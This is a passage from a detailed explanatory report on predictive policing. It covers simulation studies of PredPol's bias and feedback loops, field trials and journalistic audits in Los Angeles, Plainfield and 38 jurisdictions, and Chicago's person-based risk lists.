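1. They generated six years of crimes with the same type of model as PredPol's, in which one crime can set off others nearby.
2. They deleted crimes at random until each district had the number that its population and victimisation rate implied. The remaining crimes were the true crimes. To save computing time, they scaled the population down by a factor of 40.
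3. They made a second dataset by keeping only the share of each district's crimes that its victims would report.

The researchers fitted a forecasting model to about four years of each dataset. For each of the next 189 days, they marked the 50 squares with the highest forecasts as hot spots. Each square was one kilometre across, and together the 50 covered 5.7% of the city. They repeated the whole process 50 times, each time with a new set of crimes.

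The forecasting model closely resembled the one that had generated the simulated crimes, which made prediction unusually easy. When it was given data on all the crimes, it assigned every district about the right number of hot spots. When it was given only the reported crimes, Usaquén, where victims reported 13% of crimes, got 20.4% of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where victims reported 28%, got 126.1% of its correct number, or about 3.3 hot spots too many.

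For example, if a square in Usaquén has 10 crimes and a square in Kennedy has 5, the police will receive reports of 1.3 crimes in Usaquén and 1.4 in Kennedy, on average. The square in Kennedy therefore ranks slightly higher even though it has half as much crime.

Usaquén lost a larger share of its hot spots than the skew in its records explains. According to the survey figures, it had about 10.0% of the city's crime and 5.9% of the reported crime, so a forecast that only reproduced this skew would give it 58% of its proper share. The cut-off at 50 squares amplified the error. Kennedy's share of reported crime and its number of hot spots were both 26% too high.

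Akpinar and colleagues also recorded the lowest true crime rate among the squares that the model picked in each district. With complete data, this threshold was around 0.5 crimes a day in districts that regularly had hot spots. With reported crimes only, it varied a good deal:

| District | Residents who were victims | Victims who reported it | Crimes per day in the least dangerous hot spot |
|---|---|---|---|
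| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12% | 15% | 0.73 |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 0.27 |
| Puente Aranda | 14% | 32% | 0.32 |

The threshold was 2.7 times as high in Rafael Uribe Uribe as in Kennedy. Reporting rates alone would account for a factor of about 1.9. Some of the rest may come from how the researchers measured the threshold. On average, the model marked nearly half of Kennedy as hot spots, and the more squares it marks in a district, the more likely it is that one of them has little crime.

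These errors did not follow class lines. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, though it also contains poor neighbourhoods, and the districts that got too many hot spots ranged from middle-class Antonio Nariño to working-class Kennedy. Akpinar and colleagues expect a different pattern in cities where reporting depends more directly on income. They also did not account for whether patrols affect crime or people's willingness to report it. If patrols deter crime, a forecast based on reports might move officers away from the places where they are deterring it.

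### Why a survey doesn't repair the forecast

If a department knew each district's reporting rate, it could correct the forecasts by dividing them by that rate. Akpinar and colleagues tried this with the exact rates from their simulation. Most districts then got about the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares. In Engativá, the correction moved the threshold for becoming a hot spot even further from its correct value.

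Dividing by a district's reporting rate raises the forecast for every square in it by the same factor, which also magnifies chance differences between squares. Suppose two squares have five crimes each and victims report 20%. The police would hear about one crime in each on average, but by chance they might hear about two in the first and none in the second. Dividing by 0.2 gives estimates of 10 and 0. The district's total is correct, but the forecast ranks one square far above another that is just as dangerous.

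A better correction would need a reporting rate for each square, which would require hundreds of small surveys. These would also have to ask where each crime happened, because most surveys record only where the victim lives. Discarding some of the crimes that patrols discover, as Ensign and colleagues proposed, would not help because this data contained no such crimes.

### How much distortion does it take?

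Brantingham, an anthropologist who co-founded PredPol, looked at bias in how officers write up crimes. He argues that a prejudiced officer will play down a crime when dealing with the victim and exaggerate it when dealing with the suspect. An officer might record a Black family's burglary as vandalism, which would remove it from a burglary forecast and lead to fewer patrols. An officer who catches a Black trespasser might record a burglary, which would lead to more patrols. Since police learn about most crimes from the public, he expects officers to play down crimes much more often than they exaggerate them.

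He tested how many missing or extra crime records it takes to change PredPol's model. He simulated crime in a single place, where the background rate μ was 0.5 crimes a day and each crime set off an average of θ = 0.6 more. From a run with 620 crimes, he removed between 2% and 20% at random and refitted the model. He did the same after adding between 2% and 20%. He also ran five simulations with unaltered records to see how much the estimates varied by chance.

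Removing crime records lowered the background rate steadily, but most estimates stayed within one standard deviation of the unaltered runs until about 20% of the records were gone. Adding records had a noticeable effect once the additions exceeded about 5%. Brantingham concludes that smaller biases would be hard to tell apart from natural variation.

This is a weak reassurance, because a bias shared by many places remains after chance variation averages out. With his settings, the number of crimes in one place would vary by about 10% by chance. Averaged over 100 such places, chance variation would fall to about 1%, but if officers had removed 10% of the records in all of them, the total would still be 10% too low. A neighbourhood could therefore lose patrols year after year because of a bias that nobody could detect on any one block.

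Brantingham acknowledges that real bias would not affect crimes at random, and that places near the cut-off could gain or lose a hot spot after quite small changes. He also sets aside differences in how often victims report crimes, which can be much larger than 20%. The police in Usaquén have 54% fewer reports than they would if victims there reported crimes as often as those in Kennedy.

### PredPol against an ordinary crime map

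None of this shows that a department would do better without forecasting software. An ordinary hot-spot map uses the same records, and when Akpinar and colleagues replaced PredPol's type of model with a simple moving average of past crimes, the errors were about the same.

Semsar and colleagues made a fuller comparison using crime records from Baltimore, where police began using predictive software around 2018. They tested PredPol's published algorithm against two versions of hot-spot policing. Both hot-spot versions used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on the map for each past crime and adds the bumps together. One used the last month of records and the other about a year. PredPol also used the longer record, but it gives more weight to recent crimes.

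Each simulation covered 300 days from 1 January 2019. On the first day, the systems placed officers using all the crimes already on record. After that, they learned only about crimes that the simulation counted as detected or reported. If *k* officers were in a neighbourhood, each crime there had a probability of detection of

1 − 0.5ᵏ

which is 50% with one officer, 75% with two and 87.5% with three. In half of the settings, residents also reported 40% of crimes, wherever they happened. The researchers added each day's known crimes to the records, and the systems used these to place the next day's officers.

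There were eight settings, combining 40 or 400 officers, detection with or without reports, and either all crimes or aggravated assaults only. The researchers ran each setting 20 times and measured three things:

- **Accuracy** was the share of all crimes that officers detected.
- **The racial gap** was the difference between mainly Black and mainly White neighbourhoods. One version compared their average share of officers, and the other compared their share of officers relative to their share of crime.
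- **Inequality between neighbourhoods** was a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every neighbourhood gets the same and approaches 1 when a single neighbourhood gets everything. The researchers calculated it both for officers and for officers relative to crime.

PredPol had the highest average accuracy in seven of the eight settings. It was also the fairest system in most of them, but its fairness got worse over time in more settings than that of the one-month map, and in at least as many as that of the one-year map. The table counts settings out of eight:

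| Measure | PredPol fairest on average | PredPol got worse | One-month map got worse | One-year map got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between neighbourhoods (both versions) | 6 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap, officers relative to crime | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap, share of officers | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

PredPol's bias also grew fastest in most settings, except for the racial gap in the share of officers, which usually changed fastest with the one-month map. The one-year map changed most slowly on most measures, probably because a day of new records makes little difference to a year of old ones, whereas PredPol responds strongly to recent crimes, including those just found by patrols it directed.

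PredPol's advantage might not have lasted much longer. It was the most accurate system on the first day in four settings, but by the last day the one-year map was the most accurate in six. Semsar and colleagues think the two could also have swapped places on inequality between neighbourhoods in a longer simulation. They did not extend it, because the city's real pattern of crime would have changed too, making it hard to isolate the effect of the feedback.

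### When the extra patrols go to White neighbourhoods

Black neighbourhoods received more officers on average in most of the Baltimore simulations. But when PredPol was trained on all types of crime, its patrols gradually shifted towards White neighbourhoods in most settings. In that case, the neighbourhoods that most often got more than their share of patrols were mostly White, including Mount Vernon and Canton. When PredPol was trained only on aggravated assaults, patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods.

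The choice of crime type can therefore reverse the direction of the racial gap. It also explains why the gap sometimes narrowed. In every such case, one group's neighbourhoods started with more patrols, and the feedback was moving patrols towards the other group's. Semsar and colleagues warn that the gap might have reopened in the opposite direction if the simulation had continued.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that recorded crime is all the crime there was. If Baltimore's police had recorded a larger share of crime in Black neighbourhoods than elsewhere before 2019, the simulation would treat the excess as real crime, and the extra patrols there would appear justified. White neighbourhoods got more patrols than their recorded crime would justify, but a comparison with actual crime could look quite different. The simulation also uses one reporting rate for the whole city,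 so it cannot reproduce the problem that Akpinar and colleagues found in Bogotá.

Patrols in the simulation don't deter anyone either, so accuracy measures whether a system puts officers near crimes, not whether it prevents them. Many neighbourhoods have no crime on a given day, so their ratio of officers to crime depends on a small number that the researchers add to avoid dividing by zero. The study is useful for comparing how the three systems behave under the same assumptions, but it can't establish which Baltimore neighbourhoods have too many police.

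### Data, model or too few patrols?

Researchers disagree about where the bias comes from. Akpinar and colleagues trace it to the data, because both of their models made the same kind of error when crimes were missing from the records. But both models forecast crime from a weighted average of recent crimes nearby, and a very different model might have behaved differently.

Chapman and colleagues attribute the feedback loop to the model's assumption that crimes set off others nearby, since hot spots appeared even when they scattered crimes at random. They also tried a more realistic crime pattern, based on police data for the London borough of Hackney (which they place in Kent). With far fewer crimes per square, the feedback was weaker, but recorded crime also bore little relation to true crime, and they call the results inconclusive. The same happened when they reduced the number of crimes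 in their artificial data. One run that did produce a feedback loop had 16,000 crimes a day on a map of 1,600 squares, whereas Semsar and colleagues' data for all of Baltimore contains about 142 a day. The random-data experiment shows that a loop can start without any initial skew, but it provides little evidence of how quickly one would start at ordinary crime rates.

Semsar and colleagues object that a limited number of patrols could have created the hot spots even without the model. If a city has patrols for only ten squares, the ten it patrols will soon have more recorded crime, even when the model rates every square the same. This is a sound point about real police departments, but it doesn't quite fit the experiment. Semsar and colleagues describe Chapman and colleagues as sending police to the ten highest-ranked areas, but in the original paper the recording rate rises gradually with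 the forecast in every square.

Much of the disagreement comes from studying different kinds of bias. The Bogotá study had no feedback, so its errors came from the missing reports and the cut-off at 50 squares. Chapman and colleagues started with the same reporting rate everywhere, so any hot spots had to come from feedback, and none appeared when patrols had no effect on the records. The policing simulations by She and colleagues used the artificial crimes from the Bogotá study, but the chance of discovering a crime depended on the hot spots and not on how often victims called the police. Unfairness still grew, so feedback alone can produce large differences between the same districts.

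Semsar and colleagues conclude that both the data and the model matter. In their simulations, different systems treated neighbourhoods differently when given the same records, and PredPol favoured different neighbourhoods when given records of different types of crime. A department that tests its software on one type of crime should therefore not assume that the result holds for another.

### A penalty for unequal patrols

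If better data aren't available, a developer can change what the model aims for. In 2018 Mohler, Brantingham and three co-authors did this with PredPol's type of model. Normally, the software looks for the values of μ, θ and ω that best fit the recorded crimes. According to Semsar and colleagues, the new version adds a penalty based on demographic parity, which in this case means giving each group patrols in proportion to its numbers. In outline, the software now maximises

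fit to the records − χ × inequality of patrols between groups

where χ sets the strength of the penalty. At zero, the model is the ordinary one. As χ rises, the software accepts a worse fit in exchange for more equal patrols.

Mohler and his co-authors found that this fairness reduced accuracy, though Semsar and colleagues don't report by how much. Semsar and colleagues contrast this with their own finding that inequality between neighbourhoods tended to fall as accuracy rose. But they were comparing different systems and settings, while Mohler and his co-authors compared a model with and without the penalty. The detection rule in the Baltimore simulation also rewards spreading officers out. If two neighbourhoods have ten crimes each, two officers detect 7.5 crimes on average when they patrol the same neighbourhood and 10 when they split up.

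A penalty's true effect on accuracy also depends on the quality of the records. Suppose a penalty moves four patrols from squares with 0.5 recorded crimes a day each to squares with 0.3. If the police learn about 80% of the crimes in the first squares and only 30% in the second, the true rates are 0.625 and 1.0, so the move covers 1.5 more crimes a day. A test that used only recorded crimes would count the move as a loss of accuracy, because the patrols would cover 0.8 fewer recorded crimes a day.

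Demographic parity can also make patrols less fair to victims, because it doesn't account for how much crime each group suffers. If Bogotá applied it to districts, Suba would get 2.4 times as many patrols as Usaquén because it has 2.4 times as many residents. But only 5% of Suba's residents had been victims of crime, compared with 18% in Usaquén, so Usaquén had about 1.5 times as much crime in total.

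## What happened where the software was used: Los Angeles, 38 jurisdictions and Plainfield

The simulations of Oakland, Bogotá and Baltimore depend on assumptions about what happens when software sends officers to an area. Data from departments that tested or bought PredPol can replace some of those assumptions. In most of these jurisdictions, the software disproportionately predicted crime in Black, Latino and poorer neighbourhoods. We can't tell from the data how much of this came from biased records, and there is very little direct evidence of a feedback loop.

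### The Los Angeles trial

Between November 2011 and January 2013, Mohler and colleagues tested PredPol's algorithm in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD): Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest. For each shift, the algorithm and a crime analyst each produced a separate map with 20 boxes where they predicted burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars. A random draw each day decided which map the officers got. The maps looked alike, and neither officers nor commanders knew there were two kinds. Officers chose their own tactics in the boxes. The trial covered 510 days.

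The algorithm was better than the analysts at picking places where crime would happen. On days when officers had its maps, 4.2% of the target crimes happened inside its boxes, compared with 2.2% inside the analysts' boxes on days when officers had theirs. The algorithm also moved its boxes much less. In Southwest, 97% of its boxes stayed in the same place the next day, compared with 27% of the analyst's.

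The trial's best-known result is a 7.4% reduction in crime, but this doesn't mean that crime was 7.4% lower on the algorithm's days. The researchers fitted a line relating each day's crimes to the minutes officers spent in the boxes:

crimes = μ + β × minutes

μ is the expected number of crimes if officers spent no time in the boxes. For the algorithm's maps, β was −0.00098, or about one fewer crime per 1,000 minutes of patrol, with a standard error of 0.00043. At the average amount of patrol time, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, out of about 58. For the analysts' maps, β was −0.00047 with a standard error of 0.00051, so the effect cannot be distinguished from zero.

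The algorithm's slope and the analysts' slope differ by 0.00051, with a standard error of about 0.00067, so the difference could easily be chance. Brantingham and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the trial, acknowledged in 2018 that the data were not precise enough to say the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that summarises evaluations, nevertheless describes the difference as statistically significant.

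Using patrol time is also a problem because the draw decided which map officers got, but not how long they spent in the boxes. They went when they were free, and they probably had more free time on days with little crime. Crime would then be lower on days with more patrol time even if the patrols prevented nothing.

Comparing the days directly avoids this problem. Foothill had 346 target crimes on its 62 algorithm days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. Southwest had 981 on its 117 algorithm days and 986 on its 117 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 a day on algorithm days and 8.9 on analyst days. Overall, there was about 1% less crime on algorithm days, a difference that chance could easily produce, though the trial was too small to rule out a benefit of several per cent.

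Trials elsewhere have had mixed results. RAND, a research institute, evaluated a 2012 experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, in which some districts got forecast maps and others targeted recent hot spots. Both groups had overtime money for the work. Property crime did not change significantly in the forecast districts compared with the others. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) describes the reviews of such software as inconclusive and probably outdated. It cites a later study that found substantial benefits against property crime when marked cars did nothing but patrol areas picked by HunchLab, a rival product.

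### Arrests by race

Brantingham and colleagues used the Los Angeles trial to check whether the algorithm's maps changed whom police arrested. Across the three divisions, officers made 5,470 arrests on analyst days and 5,325 on algorithm days, after an adjustment for North Hollywood's smaller number of algorithm days. The racial breakdown of arrests hardly differed between the two (p = 0.70; chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 70% of the time).

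This comparison could not have detected much, because only 3% of the arrests on analyst days and 6% on algorithm days took place inside the boxes. The arrests inside the boxes are more informative:

| Arrests inside the boxes | Analysts' maps | Algorithm's maps |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 82 | 182 |
| Latino people | 67 | 112 |
| White people | 20 | 32 |
| Total | 169 | 326 |

Arrests in the boxes roughly doubled, and the share of arrestees who were Black rose from 49% to 56%. The change in racial breakdown was not statistically significant (p = 0.40), but there were too few arrests to rule out a real change. In Southwest, where most of these arrests were made, the Black share was 70% in the analyst's boxes and 76% in the algorithm's, with a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference of −4 to +17 percentage points.

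Brantingham and colleagues attribute the doubling to higher crime in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in Foothill. The explanation is reasonable, but the ratio is a poor test for feedback because it may not change if extra patrols lead police to both record more crimes and make more arrests.

The crime counts are also hard to reconcile with those from the original trial. The arrest study counted 714 reported crimes of all types in the algorithm's Foothill boxes. Mohler and colleagues counted 22 burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars there, although those three types made up 55% of all reported crime in Los Angeles. The larger count may cover more hours or a wider area, but neither paper explains the gap.

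Even a much larger trial of this kind could only compare the algorithm's bias with the analysts'. The analysts worked from the same police reports as the algorithm, and the same officers made the arrests. If skewed records had led both to put twice as many boxes in a Black neighbourhood as its crime warranted, the comparison would have shown no difference. Brantingham and colleagues say their results do not show whether the arrests themselves were biased. They also lacked data on stops and searches that didn't end in arrest, and only about 1.6% of the LAPD's contacts with the public are arrests.

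Randomising by day also makes a feedback loop almost impossible to detect. Whatever police recorded on an algorithm day entered the data that both the algorithm and the analyst used the next day, so a growing skew would have affected both maps. The trial lasted between five and a half and eight months in each division, and the algorithm learned from a year of records, many of them from before the trial, so a loop that builds up over years would hardly have started. Victims usually report the target crimes themselves, so discoveries by patrols would have added little to the data.

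### 5.9 million predictions

In 2021 The Markup and the technology site Gizmodo published the first independent analysis of forecasts that PredPol had delivered. A link on the LAPD's website led to the company's unsecured cloud storage, which held predictions for 70 jurisdictions. The journalists kept only the data for American police and sheriff's departments with at least six months of it, and removed predictions from outside the contract dates. This left 5.9 million predictions for 38 jurisdictions, from February 2018 to January 2021.

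The journalists matched the centre of each predicted box to a census block group, which usually has 600 to 3,000 residents and was the smallest area with recent figures on race and income. They ranked the block groups in each jurisdiction by number of predictions, then compared the top and bottom 5% with the jurisdiction as a whole.

| Group | Jurisdictions where its share was above average in the most-targeted areas | Jurisdictions where its share was above average in the least-targeted areas |
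|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 of 38 | 6 of 38 |
| Latino residents | 21 of 38 | 7 of 38 |
| White residents | 8 of 38 | 28 of 38 |

Households earning less than $45,000 a year were overrepresented in the most-targeted areas of 27 jurisdictions, while those earning more than $200,000 were overrepresented in only 8. Some of the differences were large, as in Salisbury, Maryland, where the median block group was 26% Black and the most-targeted ones averaged 51%.

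Across all block groups, the relationship was weaker. The journalists calculated rank correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The median correlation with predictions across jurisdictions was 0.16 for Black residents, 0.14 for Latino residents, −0.26 for White residents and 0.27 for low-income households. Ten jurisdictions did not follow the general pattern. In some of them, many predictions were for shopping-centre car parks or main roads, and the journalists' analysis attributed these to the better-off White residents nearby.

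Block groups are much larger than the boxes, so they can also hide differences between blocks. The journalists could look at individual blocks in 135 block groups whose population had changed little since the 2010 census. In 89 of these block groups, the most-targeted block had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the median block.

Eleven departments also supplied arrest records. The areas with the most predictions had more arrests per resident, but arrests there were no more frequent on days with a prediction than on days without one. One possible reason is that officers ignored the predictions. Police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, said they had never passed the predictions on to individual officers. Of the 13 agencies that replied to the journalists, 11 had stopped using the software.

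### More crime or more records?

Racial disparity in the forecasts does not prove bias, because an accurate forecast would send more patrols to areas with more crime. Singal (2022), in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims (Unlocked)*, made this objection to The Markup's analysis, which did not test whether the predictions were accurate.

Singal cites federal figures showing that Black Americans were about 2.2 times as likely as white Americans to be victims of a completed violent crime in 2008. Between 2006 and 2010, 54% of Black victims of violent crime reported it to the police, compared with 46% of white victims. This difference in reporting would raise a true ratio of 2.2 to a recorded ratio of about 2.6, so most of the recorded gap would be real. Singal also objects to treating every patrol as a harm. In a 2020 Gallup poll, 81% of Black Americans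 wanted police to spend at least as much time in their area as they already did.

MacDonald, PredPol's chief executive, similarly said that some areas got more boxes because their residents reported more crime. The Markup answered that victims reported only 40% of violent crimes and less than a third of property crimes in 2020, and that white and better-off victims of violent crime were less likely to report it. Singal's figures suggest that these differences in reporting are too small to explain the national gap in violent crime. But many of PredPol's predictions were for burglary and car crime, where the gap may be different, and national averages don't show local differences. In Bogotá, for example, reporting rates varied more than twofold between districts.

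Police and other experts told the journalists that the data departments fed to the software included incidents reported by officers as well as by victims. At Buena Vista, a low-income housing complex in Elgin, Illinois, police made 121 arrests in less than three years, including some of people the complex had banned from the site. Elgin's deputy police chief, Adam Schuessler, said these incidents went into the algorithm along with emergency calls. PredPol made 2,900 predictions for the complex over 29 months, compared with 154 for a mostly white area four miles away. Schuessler said police were often there because of two programmes focused on the complex, not because of the software. The patrols probably did influence the forecasts, but there is no evidence that the forecasts led police to patrol the complex.

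PredPol's founders also knew that their algorithm could produce large disparities. In a 2018 paper, Mohler, Brantingham and three co-authors added a fairness penalty to the algorithm and estimated that, without it, Latino residents of Indianapolis would have had two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. MacDonald said the company didn't adopt the fairer version because it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

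To settle the argument, researchers would need a victim survey large enough to compare small areas, with questions about where each crime happened. They could then compare areas with equal crime but different racial make-up. If the areas with more Black residents still got more predictions, the records or the algorithm would be biased against them. Researchers would also need the departments' input data, with a label on each incident an officer discovered, to measure how much of the difference came from patrols.

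### How often the forecasts were right in Plainfield

In 2023, The Markup tested the accuracy of the software's predictions using data from Plainfield, New Jersey, the only police department to supply a long enough record of officers' visits to the boxes. The department received 23,760 predictions between 25 February and 18 December 2018.

A prediction counted as correct if police had a report of the predicted type of crime in the box during the predicted shift. The journalists enlarged the boxes from 500 to 600 feet on each side to allow for imprecise addresses. They left out the 129 predictions for which an officer had visited the box, because a patrol might have prevented the crime.

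| Predicted crime | Predictions | Success rate | Reported crimes | Reported crimes that matched a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery or aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 139 | 20 (14%) |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 0.1% | 116 | 8 (7%) |

Plainfield officials insisted that the police department had rarely, if ever, used the software to direct patrols, and that any visits to the boxes were coincidences. This makes Plainfield a good place to test the forecasts' accuracy, since patrols could hardly have affected the result. But it can't provide evidence about what happens when police follow the forecasts.

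The success rates could never have been high, because serious crimes are rare in any one block during any one shift. Even if one prediction had matched each of the 139 robberies and assaults, only 2.4% of the 5,722 predictions would have been right. For burglary, the limit would have been 1.1%. Even in the Los Angeles trial, only about 1% of the algorithm's boxes in Southwest contained a target crime when officers weren't using its maps, compared with about 0.4% of the analyst's.

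The share of crimes that fell inside the predicted boxes is a better measure. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so by a rough calculation, boxes placed at random would have contained 2% of the robberies and assaults and 4% of the burglaries. The software's boxes contained 14% of the robberies and assaults and 7% of the burglaries. The Markup described the software as slightly better than throwing darts at a map, which is about right for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault. Random placement is a very low standard, though, because crime is concentrated in certain places. In Seattle, half of all reported incidents over 14 years happened on 4.5% of the city's blocks. A simple map of past crimes might have done as well as the software in Plainfield, but The Markup didn't test one.

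The success rate is so low that an officer in a box will almost never come across the predicted crime. A prediction therefore gives officers no reason to suspect anyone who happens to be there. Any benefit would have to come mainly from deterrence, and even by the favourable estimate from Los Angeles, officers had to spend about 17 hours in the boxes to prevent one crime.

### Has anyone measured a feedback loop?

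Under PredPol's formula, new records always change later forecasts, but it is uncertain whether the forecasts change what police record and, if so, in which direction.

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) came closest to measuring this. Jabri studied an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019 its police added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes they wanted predicted, which changed the boxes officers received. The software kept generating the old set of boxes, but officers no longer saw them. This allowed Jabri to compare what happened in these boxes when officers were told to go there and when they weren't, adjusting for each box's past crime and for the new boxes that officers now received.

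| Incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift | Average | Estimated effect of sending the box to officers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious violent and property crimes | 9.3 | −2.9 |
| Calls about shots fired | 0.5 | +0.6 |
| Traffic incidents | 1.7 | +0.8 (weak evidence) |

Serious crime fell by about 30%, although the confidence interval runs from almost no effect to a fall twice as large. The crime did not seem to move to neighbouring boxes. The estimated effect on shots-fired calls is larger than the average number of such calls, so its exact size is doubtful.

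PredPol's data in this jurisdiction included shots-fired calls, so an increase in them would raise the forecast for the same box and send more patrols there. The data also included most of the serious crimes, and a decrease in those would lower the forecast. Since the decrease was much larger than the increase, the overall feedback probably moved patrols away from the boxes they had visited. Traffic incidents were not in the data, but Piscataway, New Jersey, did use PredPol to predict traffic offences. Police mostly discover these offences themselves, so the same effect could have been self-reinforcing there. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback loop depends on the type of crime.

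She also found that in and around the boxes officers received, arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, but arrests of Black people did not. She found weaker evidence that arrests of Black people in traffic incidents rose inside the boxes. The Los Angeles trial was not designed to detect these racial differences, because it compared two maps rather than boxes with and without extra patrols.

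Jabri had no data on where patrols went, and she measured the immediate effect of a box during a shift, not a loop developing over years. A limited search for studies from 2024 to 2026 found no measurement of a complete loop in a working deployment. Semsar and colleagues and She and colleagues both simulated what patrols would discover. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) still relies on Ensign and colleagues' work to explain the problem.

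A lack of data is probably one reason. The Markup and Gizmodo sent more than 100 records requests to 43 agencies. Apart from Plainfield, only Portage, Michigan, supplied any record of officers' visits to the boxes, and its record covered two days.

A department could test for a feedback loop by hiding the forecasts for a random selection of places from officers for a year or more, while the software kept making them. It would also have to track its patrol cars and label each incident as reported to police or discovered by officers. If the forecasts that officers saw rose relative to the hidden ones, and discovered incidents accounted for the rise, the department would have found a loop.

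## Chicago's list of people, and the rules police now work under

PredPol forecast where crime would happen, but some police departments have also tried to forecast which people will be involved in violence. Officers can then visit, stop or arrest a particular person, and whatever they record goes into that person's file. Chicago made such forecasts from 2012 to 2019 with a series of risk models, most of them known as the Strategic Subject List. The first version didn't reduce shootings, and nobody knows whether arrests prompted by the list raised people's later scores.

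### From co-arrests to a score

A team at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the models, which went through six versions. The first version had only two inputs, according to RAND's evaluation of it, *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016). One was the number of homicide victims who had previously been arrested with the subject. The other was the number of victims one step further away, who had been arrested with one of the subject's fellow arrestees. The model gave more weight to recent links and estimated how much more likely than average the subject was to be killed. For some people the estimate was thousands of times the average, probably because of the curve the developers had fitted, so they capped the score at "500+".

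The first version therefore predicted who would become a victim, regardless of whether they had ever been violent. It still depended on police activity, because two people were linked only if officers had arrested them together. A group of friends whom police watched closely could have more links than a group in equal danger that police ignored.

Each district was supposed to get the names of its 20 highest-scoring people and anyone else who scored 500 or more. A police operations centre then changed the selection using its own intelligence, and the final list of 426 people went out in March 2013.

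Later versions predicted whether someone would be the victim or the offender in a shooting within 18 months. Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists the inputs to version 5:

- times the person had been a victim of a shooting, or of an aggravated battery or assault
- arrests for weapons offences, violence and drugs
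- age at the latest arrest
- the trend in the person's involvement in crime
- gang affiliation

Version 6 no longer used drug arrests or gang affiliation. It scored everyone police had arrested in the previous four years, a total of 399,412 people by July 2018. People who had been shot but never arrested got no score, because police gave identification numbers to arrestees but not to victims. This is a serious selection bias in a model meant to find future victims.

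### What officers did with the names

Commanders received the first list with almost no instructions. Saunders and colleagues interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts. In seven districts, officers went looking for the people on the list, often at home. In ten, officers contacted people on the list if they happened to notice them, and in the other five, officers did some of both. About two-thirds of the 48 presentations the researchers watched at management meetings didn't mention the list.

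The department later used the scores more formally. It used them to help decide who would get a "custom notification", a visit in which police warned people about the consequences of crime and offered to connect them with social services. Chicago Police Department's *Gang Violence Reduction Strategy* (2015) includes being on the list and being the victim of a shooting among the criteria for a programme of tougher prosecution for repeat offenders. From March 2015, officers also mentioned scores in arrest reports.

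### What RAND found

The department refused to assign people to the list at random, so Saunders and colleagues had to build a comparison group. They started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim but weren't on the list, and gave more weight to those who most resembled the listed people in age, race, past arrests, links and risk score. The weighted group had an effective sample size of about 273. Its risk scores were still somewhat lower, so the researchers adjusted for that. The table compares the two groups' outcomes over the following year, and a value of 1 means no difference.

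| Outcome | Listed people relative to comparison group | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | 0.01 |
| Arrest for a murder | 1.57 | 0.33 |
| Any of these weapon outcomes | 1.18 | 0.58 |
| At least one contact card (an officer's record of an encounter) | 1.48 | 0.007 |
| Any arrest | 1.22 | 0.18 |

The list had no detectable effect on who got shot. Only 3 of the city's 405 homicide victims that year were on it. Homicides across the city fell by about four a month after the list came out, but this was part of an existing trend, since the researchers got similar results when they tested start dates up to six months earlier.

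The increase in arrests for shootings is the study's best-known result, but it depends on only nine people on the list and five in the comparison group. If the groups were the same size, nine to five would be a ratio of 1.8, so the rest of the 2.88 would have to come from the statistical adjustment. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 6.7. Because the researchers tested five measures of gun violence, a strict correction for multiple tests would leave this result just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

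The list was a forecast of victims, but Chicago police told the researchers that after a shooting they looked at people on it as possible suspects. That could plausibly explain the effect, if it is real. Alternatively, the operations centre may have put people on the list whom police already suspected of violence. The comparison group couldn't account for that, because the matching used only recorded data.

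### Could an arrest raise the next score?

If detectives go through the list after a shooting and arrest a man on it, Version 5 counts the arrest as a violent incident, even if prosecutors never charge him or a court later acquits him. His score would then be higher the next time the department calculated it, and he would be more likely to come up as a suspect again.

A new arrest would also have pushed a person's score down in one way, because the model used age at the latest arrest and gave younger people higher scores. If a man last arrested at 22 was arrested again at 27, the change in that input would have lowered his score. Whether his total score rose would have depended on the type of arrest and the weight the model gave each input.

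The loop also needs regular updates, and Chicago had few. According to the US National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), John Hollywood, one of RAND's evaluators, told an Academies workshop that the department produced the pilot list once and never updated it. Arrests during the pilot therefore couldn't have changed anyone's place on it. The scores from August 2016 stayed the same until January 2019. A new version could still have closed the loop, for example if arrests prompted by the 2013 list counted towards the 2016 scores. No one evaluated versions 2 to 5, so there is no evidence either way. RAND didn't find a significant increase in arrests overall, but its figures are compatible with anything from a 9% decrease to a 61% increase.

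Using the list to find suspects could also make the model look more accurate. According to its developers, 29% of the top 400 people in a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. Police usually identify a shooter by arresting someone, so extra arrests of listed people would count as correct predictions. This probably didn't inflate the figure much. Hollywood said Chicago solved so few shootings that the list mostly identified victims.

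Los Angeles had a much more direct feedback loop. Its LASER programme gave people five points each for a violent crime on their record, a gang affiliation, an arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation. This produced too many names to be useful, so the police department added one point for every contact with police. The department sent officers bulletins about the people with the highest scores and told officers to stop and interview them.

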